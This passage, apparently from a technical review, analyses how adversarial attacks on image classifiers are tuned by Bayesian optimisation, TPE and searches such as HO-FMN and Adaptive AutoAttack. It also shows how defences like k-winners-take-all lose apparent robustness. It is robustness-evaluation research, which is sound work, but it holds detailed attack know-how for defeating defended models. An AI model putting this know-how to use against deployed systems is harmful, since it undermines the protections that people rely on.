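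$$\mathrm{EI}(h) = (Q_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{Q_{\text{best}} - \mu}{s}$$

Here μ and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation at h, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Φ(z) is also the predicted chance that the trial beats the best result so far.

Suppose that the best median perturbation so far is 0.050. Candidate A should do slightly better, and the model is confident about it. Candidate B should do worse, but the model is less sure:

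| Candidate | Mean μ | Deviation s | Chance of beating 0.050 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.049 | 0.001 | 84% | 0.00108 |
| B | 0.052 | 0.004 | 31% | 0.00079 |
| B, if less certain | 0.052 | 0.006 | 37% | 0.00153 |

B loses to A with a deviation of 0.004 but wins with 0.006. Its predicted result is no better, and it will probably fail to beat 0.050, but if it does beat 0.050, it may do so by a large margin.

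A typical search begins with a handful of trials spread evenly over the allowed ranges, because a Gaussian process can't make useful predictions without data. The search then repeats three steps until the trials run out: it fits the Gaussian process to the results so far, finds the settings with the highest expected improvement, and runs the attack with them.

### The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator

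The distance r in the kernel makes sense for numbers such as step sizes, but less so for a choice between two loss functions. One alternative is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which James Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011. TPE estimates which settings tend to go with good results, whereas a Gaussian process predicts results from settings.

TPE first sorts the trials by result and splits them. The best fraction γ, say a quarter, forms the good group, and the remaining trials form the other. It then estimates the density of settings in each group, ℓ(h) for the good one and g(h) for the rest. For a numerical setting, it places a small bump at each value tried and adds the bumps together. For a choice from a list, it counts how often each option occurs. Bergstra and colleagues showed that, if improvement means beating the result that separates the two groups, then

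$$\mathrm{EI}(h) \;\propto\; \left(\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,\frac{g(h)}{\ell(h)}\right)^{-1}$$

so the most promising settings are those with the highest ratio ℓ(h)/g(h). TPE draws candidates from ℓ and runs the one with the highest ratio.

Take 20 trials with a choice between two losses. Among the best five, four used the logit loss, which compares the raw scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class, and one used cross-entropy. Among the other 15, five used the logit loss and ten used cross-entropy. The ratio is 0.80/0.33 = 2.4 for the logit loss and 0.20/0.67 = 0.3 for cross-entropy. By the formula, the logit loss has about five times the expected improvement. TPE therefore favours it without excluding cross-entropy. (In practice, implementations add a little weight to every option, so that one unlucky trial cannot rule an option out.)

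"Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only if an earlier choice has a certain value, such as momentum, which only some optimisers use. The tuning library Optuna includes TPE, and *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) used it to tune several learning algorithms, with 250 trials each, before comparing them. The paper did not fix the random seeds during the search, and it stopped a trial early if the trial was doing worse than the median of earlier trials at the same point.

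SMAC, another widely used tool, replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. According to *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022), the forest can handle numerical and categorical settings together.

### HO-FMN tunes an attack for 12 models

The attack that Mura and colleagues tuned is the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN. Unlike PGD, it has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Each iteration has two parts:

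1. Take a gradient step on the perturbation and project the result back to the current size limit.
2. Adjust the limit, making it smaller if the altered image fools the model and larger if it does not.

The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has seen for each image. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack would need a separate run for each. For example, if the sizes of these perturbations for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and 25% at a budget of 0.05.

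Mura and colleagues rewrote FMN so that a tester can change its loss, optimiser and step-size scheduler. The optimiser turns gradients into steps. It might be plain gradient descent or Adam, which rescales each step according to recent gradients. The scheduler reduces the step size over the run, for instance along a cosine curve or whenever progress stalls.

For each of 12 robust models, the researchers ran 12 separate searches, one for each combination of these components they considered, so the Gaussian process only had to cover the remaining settings, such as the initial step size. Each search had 32 trials, which makes 384 for each model. The first eight trials in a search were quasi-random, so they covered the ranges more evenly than random draws would, and Bayesian optimisation chose the other 24. The score for a trial was the median perturbation on a set of tuning images.

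They then used the settings they had found to attack a separate set of test images. This makes the comparison with the default attack fair, because each attack runs with only one group of settings on the test images.

On model M1, robust accuracy at the usual budget was 74.4% under the original FMN and 71.7% under the tuned version, HO-FMN. On M9, the figures were 63.5% and 59.6%. The original FMN had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 2.7% of the test images on M1 and 3.9% on M9. APGD, which needs no search, left slightly lower robust accuracy than HO-FMN on two of the models.

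### How much of the gain comes from the settings?

Many of the reductions in robust accuracy in HO-FMN come from runs that changed the loss as well as the numerical settings, so Bayesian optimisation cannot be credited with the whole reduction. The rows that keep FMN's original loss, optimiser and scheduler give a cleaner comparison. In one of them, robust accuracy on M7 fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. However, the tuned attack in these rows also uses the rewritten version of FMN. Running the rewritten attack with the original settings would separate the effect of tuning from that of the rewrite.

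An earlier version of the work, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), shows how much the loss can matter. It tuned FMN on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, separately for every combination of loss, optimiser and scheduler. Instead of a Gaussian process, it used a local search with early stopping, which takes less computation. The logit loss worked better than cross-entropy for every choice of optimiser and scheduler. Robust accuracy on the tuning images, averaged over the nine models, was between 64% and 68% with the logit loss and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. With Adam and a scheduler that acts only when progress stalls, switching from the logit loss to cross-entropy raised the average from 64% to 96%.

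Cross-entropy performed poorly in this attack even after tuning. The gap between losses is probably specific to FMN or to this implementation of it. In Croce and Hein's experiments, average robust accuracy under APGD differed by only about five points between cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio loss.

In the settings that Floris and colleagues list, the best initial step size with Adam ranged from 4.1 to 9.6 across the nine models. The researchers did not attack one model with another's settings, so the differences may have little effect, and each model may not need its own value. Two pairs of models had exactly the same settings to three decimal places, which could hardly happen unless the searches had tried some of the same candidates. This suggests that the settings are less precisely fitted to each model than they look.

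In the same work, the researchers judged the tuned attack comparable to AutoAttack on 1,000 test images that were not used for tuning. On the tuning images, the tuned attack left one model with 56% robust accuracy, against 63% for AutoAttack. That comparison needs some care, because the AutoAttack figure comes from the RobustBench leaderboard and the 56% comes from 100 images, which gives it a standard error of about five points.

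The median perturbation is not quite the right target when measuring robust accuracy at a single budget. If a model has 70% robust accuracy at 8/255, the median image needs a change larger than 8/255, and robust accuracy depends on images around the 30th percentile. A search that minimised that percentile might lower robust accuracy further. Mura and colleagues wanted the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, and the median is a sensible compromise for that.

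Several of the best settings in HO-FMN were also at the edge of the search range, so values outside it may work better, as with Moon and colleagues' grid for NES. The drops also don't show that a Gaussian process was necessary, because they come from comparing a search with no search. A random search with 32 trials per combination might have found settings nearly as good.

### Bayesian optimisation of the perturbation itself

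Several attacks use Bayesian optimisation without tuning anything. They apply it to the inner problem, where each trial is a candidate perturbation:

| | Searching for a perturbation | Searching for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | Dozens to thousands of pixel values | Usually fewer than 20 settings |
| One trial | One query | A complete attack on a set of images |
| Result | One adversarial example | Settings for attacking a whole model |

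Papers on both are often called "Bayesian optimisation attacks", although a success in the left-hand column is no evidence about default settings.

*BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack of the first kind for models that return all their scores. The attack maximises the log-probability of the target class minus the logarithm of the other classes' total probability. Each new query tests the perturbation with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted value plus a bonus for uncertainty.

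Gaussian processes usually work well with up to about 20 unknowns, but images have far more. The attack therefore searches over a small grid, such as 14 × 14 values for each colour channel, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. That grid still has 588 unknowns, so one variant divides them into groups and models the objective as a sum of separate functions, one per group.

The size of the small grid is a setting of the attack, and another variant chooses it during the run. At regular intervals, it shrinks all the perturbations it has already queried to each candidate size and fits a Gaussian process to each version of the data. It keeps the size with the highest marginal likelihood, whose logarithm for t queries is

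$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top K^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log|K| \;-\; \tfrac{t}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. Because the attack reuses old queries, comparing sizes takes computing time but no further queries. A search over complete runs cannot reuse queries this way, since the attack queries different images when the step size or sampling width changes.

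The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded. GenAttack, for comparison, is a genetic algorithm that evolves a population of candidate images.

| Dataset and query limit | Fixed grid size | Learned grid size | Fixed size, grouped unknowns | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 82% | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 72% | 87% | 87% | 68% |
| ImageNet, 2,000 | 16% | 32% | 60% | 12% |

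Learning this one setting raised the success rate by about 15 points on each dataset and doubled it on ImageNet. In a smaller test on five CIFAR-10 images, the best size differed from image to image, which is a reason to choose it separately for each one. However, the developers of a different attack had recommended the fixed size used on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ru and colleagues did not compare the learned size with the best single size for the whole dataset, so part of the gain may come from replacing a poor default. They attacked only 50 images per dataset, with nine target classes for each image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

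*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to models that return only a label. Its objective is 0 if the perturbation fools the model and −1 if it does not. With a limit of 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 10.3% for Sign-OPT. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 70.4% of images and Sign-OPT on 31.9%.

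The Gaussian process may contribute little to this success. Every result is −1 until the attack succeeds, and the attack stops at its first success, so the model never gets data showing that one perturbation is better than another. It can only steer new queries away from old ones, as Shukla and colleagues describe. They found that other rules for choosing the next query worked equally well, including one that uses only the predicted mean and ignores uncertainty. Successful attacks on ResNet-50 needed only 46 queries on average.

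The restricted search space probably contributes more than Bayesian optimisation itself. For attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, the method searches over coarse blocks of pixels, and most of its first random perturbations push a block to the limit of the budget. In an ℓ2 attack, replacing smooth waves with random patterns reduced the success rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. A comparison with random sampling of coarse patterns, without a Gaussian process, would measure the contribution of Bayesian optimisation more directly.

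Tuning was also uneven in the comparison with Sign-OPT. Shukla and colleagues chose the size of the search space on a small set of validation images, trying between 5 and 18 values per side, but ran the competing attacks with the settings their papers suggested. They expect the older attacks to come close to the same success rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

*GRAPE* (2026) tests Bayesian optimisation in many dimensions by using it to attack MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, with 784 and 1,024 unknowns respectively.

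### Tuning a black-box attack

The inner problem can also be a black-box attack. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) used SMAC to tune DACES, a version of CMA-ES for models that return only a label. DACES starts at the original image and quickly widens its search distribution until at least one sample fools the model, then looks for adversarial examples closer to the original. The researchers tuned it automatically to avoid a long search by hand, since CMA-ES as they ran it has 16 settings and their changes added two more.

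Their objective was the area under the curve of ℓ2 distance against the number of queries. It rewards settings that make progress early as well as those that end close to the original image. Because CMA-ES is random, they wanted to test each group of settings with ten seeds on four networks and 200 images, which would have taken 8,000 attacks. They reduced this to 800 by giving each seed its own 20 images.

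The search also saved queries by stopping weak candidates early. Most groups of settings ran for only about 600 queries per image, and the better ones went on to about 4,300 or the full 30,000. This works if early results predict late ones, which they may not. In the ImageNet results, the Triangle Attack had less than half the average distance of DACES after 1,000 queries, at 8.9 against 20.1, but was far behind after 30,000, at 5.5 against 1.6. If two groups of settings differ in the same way, early stopping would discard the one that does better over the full run.

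The search reduced the population size from a default of 60 to 23, close to the lower limit of 20. With the tuned settings, DACES had the smallest average distance over seven ImageNet networks, but on VGG-16 the rival attack CGBA found adversarial examples at about half the distance (0.70 against 1.45). On CIFAR-100, the researchers kept the ImageNet settings but reduced the step size to a tenth by hand, and HopSkipJump did slightly better than DACES on average.

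One would expect these results from settings chosen for their average performance across several networks. The search produced a better default, and a tester could repeat it on a single model to tune the attack to that model.

Researchers still run NES with inherited settings. In a September 2026 version of their paper, Roith and colleagues used the familiar sampling width of 0.001 and 50 samples per step. Their initial step size was 0.1, twice the budget of 0.05. With a sign step, a step size this large moves every pixel value to one of its two limits at the first update, and the attack then relies on the rule from Ilyas and colleagues' code to shorten later steps. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, NES succeeded on every image but took a median of 1,786 queries, compared with 310 for consensus-based optimisation. Settings chosen for speed might narrow that gap.

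Other recent work does little tuning or tunes without Bayesian optimisation. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* picks each method's step size from four values and fixes the sampling width at 0.5. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests defences with ten attacks that build adversarial examples on one network and try them on another, and it leaves most settings at their library defaults. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares several general-purpose optimisers without tuning them, and names tuning as the next step. *ARMOR* (2026) uses language models instead of a statistical model to adjust the settings of three established attacks while the attacks run.

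A Bayesian search for NES would tune only the sampling width and step size (both on a log scale), the number of samples per step, the momentum and the loss. The first four suit a Gaussian process, so the tester could run a separate search for each loss, as Mura and colleagues did, or use TPE for all five. The query limit and the number of samples per step would determine the number of steps. The search ranges would have to be wide, because Hayes's results suggest that sampling widths from 0.0001 to 0.01 all work on an undefended network, whereas a model with a jagged loss may need 0.1 or more.

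On an easy model, nearly every group of settings would break nearly every image within the limit, so robust accuracy would be too similar across groups to guide the search. The median number of queries, or an area under a curve like the one Duwe and colleagues used, would still distinguish good settings from bad ones. On a hard model, most attacks fail and the median number of queries may not exist, so the average loss the attack reaches would be a better guide.

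## What changes when the algorithm, the loss and the settings are searched together?

Mura and colleagues searched over losses and settings but used only one attack algorithm, FMN. Yao and colleagues' tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, also searches over algorithms and can replace parts of the defended network with parts that are easier to attack. On 10 of 24 defences, robust accuracy was 3 to 51 percentage points lower under Adaptive AutoAttack than under AutoAttack. The two tools gave similar results on the other 14.

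The tool assumes an attacker who has the model's full implementation but does not know how its developers trained it. It first chooses a version of the network to attack, then builds a sequence of three attacks against that version.

### Choosing a surrogate network

Some defences obfuscate gradients with a particular layer, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The tool looks for a surrogate, an altered copy of the network with better gradients. It can make two kinds of change:

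- It can remove a layer whose input and output have the same size.
- It can keep the layer when computing the model's answer but replace it when computing gradients. The replacement is the identity function, a single convolution layer, or a small two-layer network. The tool trains the last two to imitate the original layer.

The tool tries every possible replacement and then every possible removal, and scores each resulting surrogate network by how well APGD with the cross-entropy loss does against it. It uses the surrogate only to find candidate images and then checks each one on the original model, so a change to the network cannot produce a false success.

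The best replacement depends on the layer. One CIFAR-10 defence uses thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of bits. Against it, APGD left 18.5% robust accuracy with the identity function as the replacement, 8.9% with one convolution layer and 3.7% with the two-layer network. For JPEG compression, the identity function worked best because the trained replacements can overfit.

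The search is not fully joint, because the tool chooses a surrogate before it tries other attacks. It could therefore miss a change to the network that helps NES but not APGD, for example.

### What the search can combine

The tool chooses from eight algorithms, six of which have already come up: APGD, PGD, FAB, Square Attack, NES and Carlini–Wagner. The other two are FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which takes a single gradient step, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where a linear approximation of the model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept older, weaker attacks. A weak attack can succeed against a defence that rejects suspicious inputs because the attack does not make the model overconfident.

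The search covers five losses, including cross-entropy, the difference of logits ratio, and a hinge loss that subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong-class score. Each loss can push the model away from the correct class, towards a chosen wrong class, or both at once. Each can use raw scores or probabilities, except cross-entropy, which always uses probabilities. That makes 27 forms of loss. The search also chooses how often to repeat an attack and, for models with random components, how many gradient computations to average at each step.

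APGD was the first attack in the sequence for 18 of the 24 defences. The first attack used the hinge loss for nine defences and cross-entropy for only two. So the search usually kept an algorithm that AutoAttack already contains and changed its loss and settings. These counts are only weak evidence that the hinge loss is the best of the five losses, because the top candidates in a search tend to perform about equally well.

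### The NES part of the search space

For NES, the search covers three numerical settings, with ranges that exclude the values in the original attack:

| Setting | Range in Adaptive AutoAttack | Original 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 20 to 80 | 231 for the median image |
| Step size, as a fraction of the budget | 0.01 to 0.1, on a log scale | 0.2 |
| Samples per step | 400 to 4,000 | 50 |
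| Sampling width | Not searched | 0.001 |

These ranges favour a few accurate steps over many rough ones. That is reasonable for an attacker with a private copy of the model and no query limit, since even the smallest combination takes 8,000 model evaluations per image and the largest takes 320,000. However, some combinations have too few steps, or steps too small, to use the full budget. With 40 steps of 0.01, for example, a pixel value can move by at most 40% of the budget. If settings were drawn at random from these ranges, about a third of the draws would fall short of the full budget.

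The search never varies NES's sampling width, although a model with a jagged loss may need an unusually large one. A search that finds NES ineffective against a defence may therefore have used the wrong width throughout. Yao and colleagues based their NES code on Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, but Foolbox's documentation lists no NES attack and so gives no default width.

NES can also exceed the time limit. Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the model, and gave any attack that exceeded the limit the worst possible score. In one search of 100 trials with a limit of 0.5 seconds, NES timed out, and the Parzen estimator tried it only 7 times, compared with 18 for APGD. When they raised the limit from 1 second to 30 on one defence, the search chose NES, and robust accuracy fell from 63.6% to 17.7%.

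### Sixty-four trials, cut to one

To choose the first attack in the sequence, the tool runs 64 trials. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator proposes each one, and the tool scores it by the share of 100 images that it breaks. A small term based on the cross-entropy loss separates candidates that break equally many images. (The published formula subtracts this term, so its weight has to be negative if the tie-break is to favour attacks that raise the loss.)

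A hundred images are too few to separate good candidates reliably. If an attack breaks about half of them, the standard error of its success rate is 5 points. Testing all 64 attacks on all 10,000 images would take 640,000 runs, counting one run for each image attacked. The tool instead uses successive halving, a method that repeatedly drops the worst candidates and tests the rest more thoroughly. Here it keeps a quarter each time, in spite of the name, and doubles the number of images:

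| Round | Attacks tested | Images | Runs | Attacks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1 |

The total is 11,200 runs, less than 2% of the full comparison. The standard error falls to about 3.5 points in the second round and 2.5 in the third. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more precise, because all the attacks in a round are run on the same images.

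This method runs every attack to its end, whereas Duwe and colleagues used early stopping for DACES. An attack that starts slowly is therefore at no disadvantage unless it exceeds the time limit. A good attack can still lose if 16 others happen to do better on the first 100 images.

The winning attack then runs on the whole test set. The tool removes the images this attack breaks and starts a new search, with 64 trials, on images drawn from the rest. It then runs a third search in the same way. An attack that would do poorly on the full test set can therefore win the second search if it breaks images that the first attack missed. The final score takes the worst case for each image over the three attacks, as AutoAttack's does over its four.

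Choosing attacks one at a time can miss the best combination, but three attacks chosen this way still break at least 70% as many images as the best three, if each search finds the best attack for the remaining images. Suppose the best three attacks in the search space would together break N images. At each step, at least one of those three must break a third or more of the N images that are still unbroken. The attack chosen next breaks at least as many images, so it closes at least a third of the gap between the number already broken and N. After three attacks, at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the original gap remains. A search of 64 trials can only approximate the best attack at each step, so it doesn't guarantee this result.

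The second and third attacks were sometimes of little use. When no candidate broke any of the remaining images, the search chose by tie-break and occasionally picked FGSM or DeepFool for no good reason. This doesn't hurt the score, but it takes time.

### How much do the settings contribute?

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of settings alone in an ablation with PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They kept the library's version of each attack's loss and compared the best of the four attacks under default settings with the best configuration the search found. Across nine defences, tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The largest drop was 17.7 points, from 35.0% to 17.3%. (The paper's text gives the largest improvement as 17.3, which is the accuracy that remained.) On three of the nine defences, tuning changed the result by 0.3 points or less.

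PGD benefited most from tuning. On four defences it was the best attack both before and after tuning, and changing only its settings lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points on average. The tuned versions typically took more than 60 steps, each about a tenth of the budget. Yao and colleagues give the default as 40 steps of 1/40 of the budget, although Foolbox's documentation lists 1/30 for the ℓ∞ norm and 1/40 for ℓ2. Forty steps of 1/40 can only just move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, so the gain from longer steps fits what Brendel and colleagues found for PGD.

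Not all of this gain comes from better step sizes. The search could also repeat PGD up to ten times and average up to 40 gradient computations per step, while the default attack does neither. Averaging should help a good deal against three of the four defences, because they have random components. Running the default attack with the same repeats and averaging would show how much the step size contributes.

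The library defaults were also a weak baseline. Eight of the nine defences appear in another of the paper's experiments too, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attack | Mean robust accuracy on eight defences |
|---|---|
| Best of four library attacks, default settings | 23.1% |
| Best of four library attacks, tuned settings | 17.2% |
| AutoAttack | 12.9% |
| Adaptive AutoAttack, full search | 10.0% |

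Tuning from library defaults lowered average robust accuracy by 5.9 points, but AutoAttack lowered it further without tuning. The full search improved on AutoAttack by 2.9 points. How much a tester gains from tuning therefore depends heavily on which fixed attack they would otherwise use. The ranking also differed on some defences. On one with random components, PGD left 14.5% robust accuracy with library defaults and 8.4% after tuning, whereas AutoAttack left 22.3%.

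In a separate ablation, restricting the search to two untargeted losses computed from raw scores lowered its average score by 3 points. The effects of loss and settings can't be added together, because the two experiments had different baselines.

The Parzen estimator contributed less. Yao and colleagues compared it with random search on the nine defences, running each search five times with 100 trials and 100 images. The estimator's best score was 1.3 points higher on average and up to 8 points higher on one defence. These scores come from the same 100 images that guided the search, so the advantage on the full test set may be smaller. Yao and colleagues found random search competitive, and it is simpler and easier to run in parallel. The result supports the suspicion that random search would also have found many of the improvements that Mura and colleagues obtained with a Gaussian process.

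Enlarging the search space had little effect on the strength of the attacks found. Yao and colleagues doubled the number of algorithms and losses by adding deliberately useless ones, such as an attack that picks a random point within the budget. With 64 trials, average robust accuracy on the eight defences rose from 9.96% to 10.30%, and with 96 trials it returned to 9.97%. Halving the number of images in the original search gave 10.12%. One reason for this stability is that a single strong attack is often enough, and the tool has three chances to find one.

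The tool can only combine what people have put into its search space, and in 2021 Yao and colleagues expected human experts to keep inventing new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents redesigned and tuned attacks on language models at the same time. The agents did better than Bayesian tuning of existing attacks, mostly by recombining known parts and adjusting their settings.

### Attacks that start where the last one stopped

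In Adaptive AutoAttack, every attack in the sequence starts from the original image or a random point near it. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed chains in which each attack starts from the previous attack's output. The first attack might bring the image close to the point where the model changes its answer, and the second might then move it past that point. After each attack, the method projects the image back into the allowed region around the original.

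The search chooses a sequence of attacks and, for each attack, the number of steps and the maximum size of the change it may make. Varying this maximum does not alter the threat model, because the projection still keeps the whole chain within the overall budget. Mao and colleagues did not search for the step size, but used Croce and Hein's rule to adapt it during the run. With eight values for each setting, six attacks and the option of doing nothing, there are (8 × 8 × 7)³ possible chains of three, or about 90 million.

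The search used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of attack chains, combines and mutates them, and selects the better ones. The objective rewards low robust accuracy and penalises gradient computations. The best chain for CIFAR-10 ran 50 steps of a targeted attack that tries several classes, another 25 steps of the same attack, and then 125 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper reports 800 gradient computations for this method and 4,850 for AutoAttack.

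Mao and colleagues tested a chain from a search on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and also searched separately for each model. The table gives robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Models | AutoAttack | One chain for all models | Separate chain for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean of seven | 37.8% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 40.0% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
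| ImageNet, feature denoising | 21.5% | 19.4% | 19.3% |

Most of the improvement came from a better attack. Searching again for each model lowered robust accuracy by only about another 0.1 points, which is some of the clearest evidence that a good fixed attack can work almost as well as one searched for each model. This evidence applies mainly to adversarially trained models, though. Yao and colleagues made their largest gains on other kinds of defence, using losses and surrogate networks that Mao and colleagues did not search over.

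The search method mattered more here than in Adaptive AutoAttack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 52.1% after a random search of 100 chains, 50.0% after Bayesian optimisation and 49.2% after the genetic algorithm. But the comparison is unfair to random search, which took 8 hours, whereas Bayesian optimisation took five days on one graphics processor and the genetic algorithm took three. AutoAttack, which can be downloaded and used without any search, left 49.25% on the same model, so random search and Bayesian optimisation both produced weaker attacks than AutoAttack.

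The paper's most dramatic result has a different explanation, because it comes from chaining attacks with no overall limit on how much they change the image. Two models that tell birds from bicycles kept 95–100% accuracy under several separate attacks, including one that rotates and shifts the image and one that applies common corruptions such as fog. Their accuracy fell to 7.9% and 4.0% under a chain of attacks. The chain that Mao and colleagues show applies fog twice before adding a further perturbation. The chained attack therefore changes the image more than any one of its parts, so we can't tell from the drop how much the separate attacks had missed under their own rules.

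### A different method with nearly the same name

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adapts a single white-box attack while it runs, as APGD does, and keeps its constants the same for every defence. The method does not search over algorithms, losses or settings.

The attack restarts many times, and each restart begins with a few steps that push the model's class scores in a random direction to give the main attack varied starting points. Liu and colleagues examined 11 defended models and found that the directions that led to successful attacks were not evenly spread. Lowering the correct class's score first helped on some models, while raising it first helped on others, and they suspect the latter is a sign of gradient obfuscation. Their method records which directions worked in the first restart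 and favours similar ones in later restarts.

Before each restart, the method also ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest values, since the attack is least likely to succeed on them. It drops a larger share each time and gives the remaining images more steps. Dropped images count as robust, so the score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. On nearly 50 defended models, the method measured lower robust accuracy than earlier attacks, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

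Both papers abbreviate their method's name to A³, so a robustness score labelled "A³" could come from a search made specifically for the defence being tested or from a procedure that is the same for every defence.

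## Which defences lose their apparent robustness when the attack is tuned?

Replacing a good fixed attack with a tuned one barely changes the scores of most adversarially trained models, but it often causes much larger drops for defences that obfuscate gradients, add randomness or reject suspicious inputs. One of the largest drops was for k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defence designed to make the gradient useless, whose robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 17.7%.

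### How k-winners-take-all makes the loss jagged

A neural network passes each layer's output through an activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace it with a function that keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the others to zero:

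$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In their main tests, k is 10% or 20% of the layer's width.

Suppose a layer outputs 2.0 and 1.9, and its activation function keeps only the larger value. The next layer multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by −3, then adds the products, so the result is 6. If a small change to the image raises the 1.9 to 2.1, the function keeps that value instead, and the result drops to −6.3. ReLU keeps both values, so the result moves smoothly from 0.3 to −0.3.

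The gradient does not reveal this jump in advance, because the second value contributes nothing to the result until it wins, and so the derivative with respect to it is zero. In a deep network, a switch in one layer also changes the inputs to the next and can cause more switches there. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to switch the winners. Training still works because a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few training images at a time, which hardly affects the total loss.

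On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ReLU network had 43.6% robust accuracy under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues tried, and an adversarially trained k-WTA network had 50.7%. Without adversarial training, the ReLU network had 0% and the k-WTA network 13.1%. Most of these attacks followed the gradient. The one black-box attack built adversarial examples on a different network and tested them on the defended one.

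In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out that such transfer attacks are often weak and that the gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps. They tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, though the largest change in the plot was only 0.1%.

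They therefore estimated the gradient from random probes, with these settings:

| Setting | Attack on k-WTA | Original 2018 NES attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling width | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.001 |
| Samples per step | 20,000 | 50 |
| Steps | 100 | 231 for the median image |

At a budget of 8/255, this attack left 0% robust accuracy on the ordinary k-WTA network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

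The wide probes matter for the same reason as on the rippled loss in an earlier section. Take a single jump of height J at a distance a from the current point. The gradient is zero on both sides of it, but the average loss over Gaussian probes of width σ has the slope

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the standard normal density. If the jump is 8/255 away, this slope is about 7.7J at a width of 8/255 and practically zero at a width of 0.001, because no probe reaches the jump. (The formula printed in the paper averages gradients at the probes, not losses, and so would miss the jumps. The text describes a black-box attack based on finite differences, and Yao and colleagues refer to it as NES, so the formula is probably a slip.)

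The defence seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, since the ReLU network kept 43.6%. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several combined defences. If the attack used in training cannot find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist them.

### Algorithm, settings or computing time?

The drop to 17.7% comes from a test by Yao and colleagues of an adversarially trained k-WTA network at a budget of 4/255:

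| Attack | Robust accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four library attacks, default settings | 64.7% | – |
| Best of the same four, tuned settings | 62.4% | – |
| AutoAttack | 64.91% | 157 minutes |
| Full search, up to 1 second per image for each attack | 63.56% | 100 minutes |
| Full search, up to 30 seconds, which chose NES | 17.70% | 2,280 minutes |

Tuning the settings of the gradient-based library attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 2.3 points. At default settings, the strongest of these attacks was FGSM, which takes a single step. PGD takes 40 steps and should do better than FGSM if the gradient is a useful guide, so FGSM's lead is a sign of gradient obfuscation.

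The large drop came when the search selected NES, but computing time increased along with the change in algorithm. The final attack took almost 15 times as long as AutoAttack, and the search that found it took another 1,548 minutes. NES also evaluated the model more times per image than AutoAttack's Square Attack does.

More computing time might therefore have helped AutoAttack too. On another k-WTA network, Croce and Hein measured 20.44% robust accuracy with one run of Square Attack and 5,000 queries. With ten restarts of the same attack and 10,000 queries each, they measured 8.0% on 500 images. A longer run of PGD seems less promising, given the 400-step attack's results.

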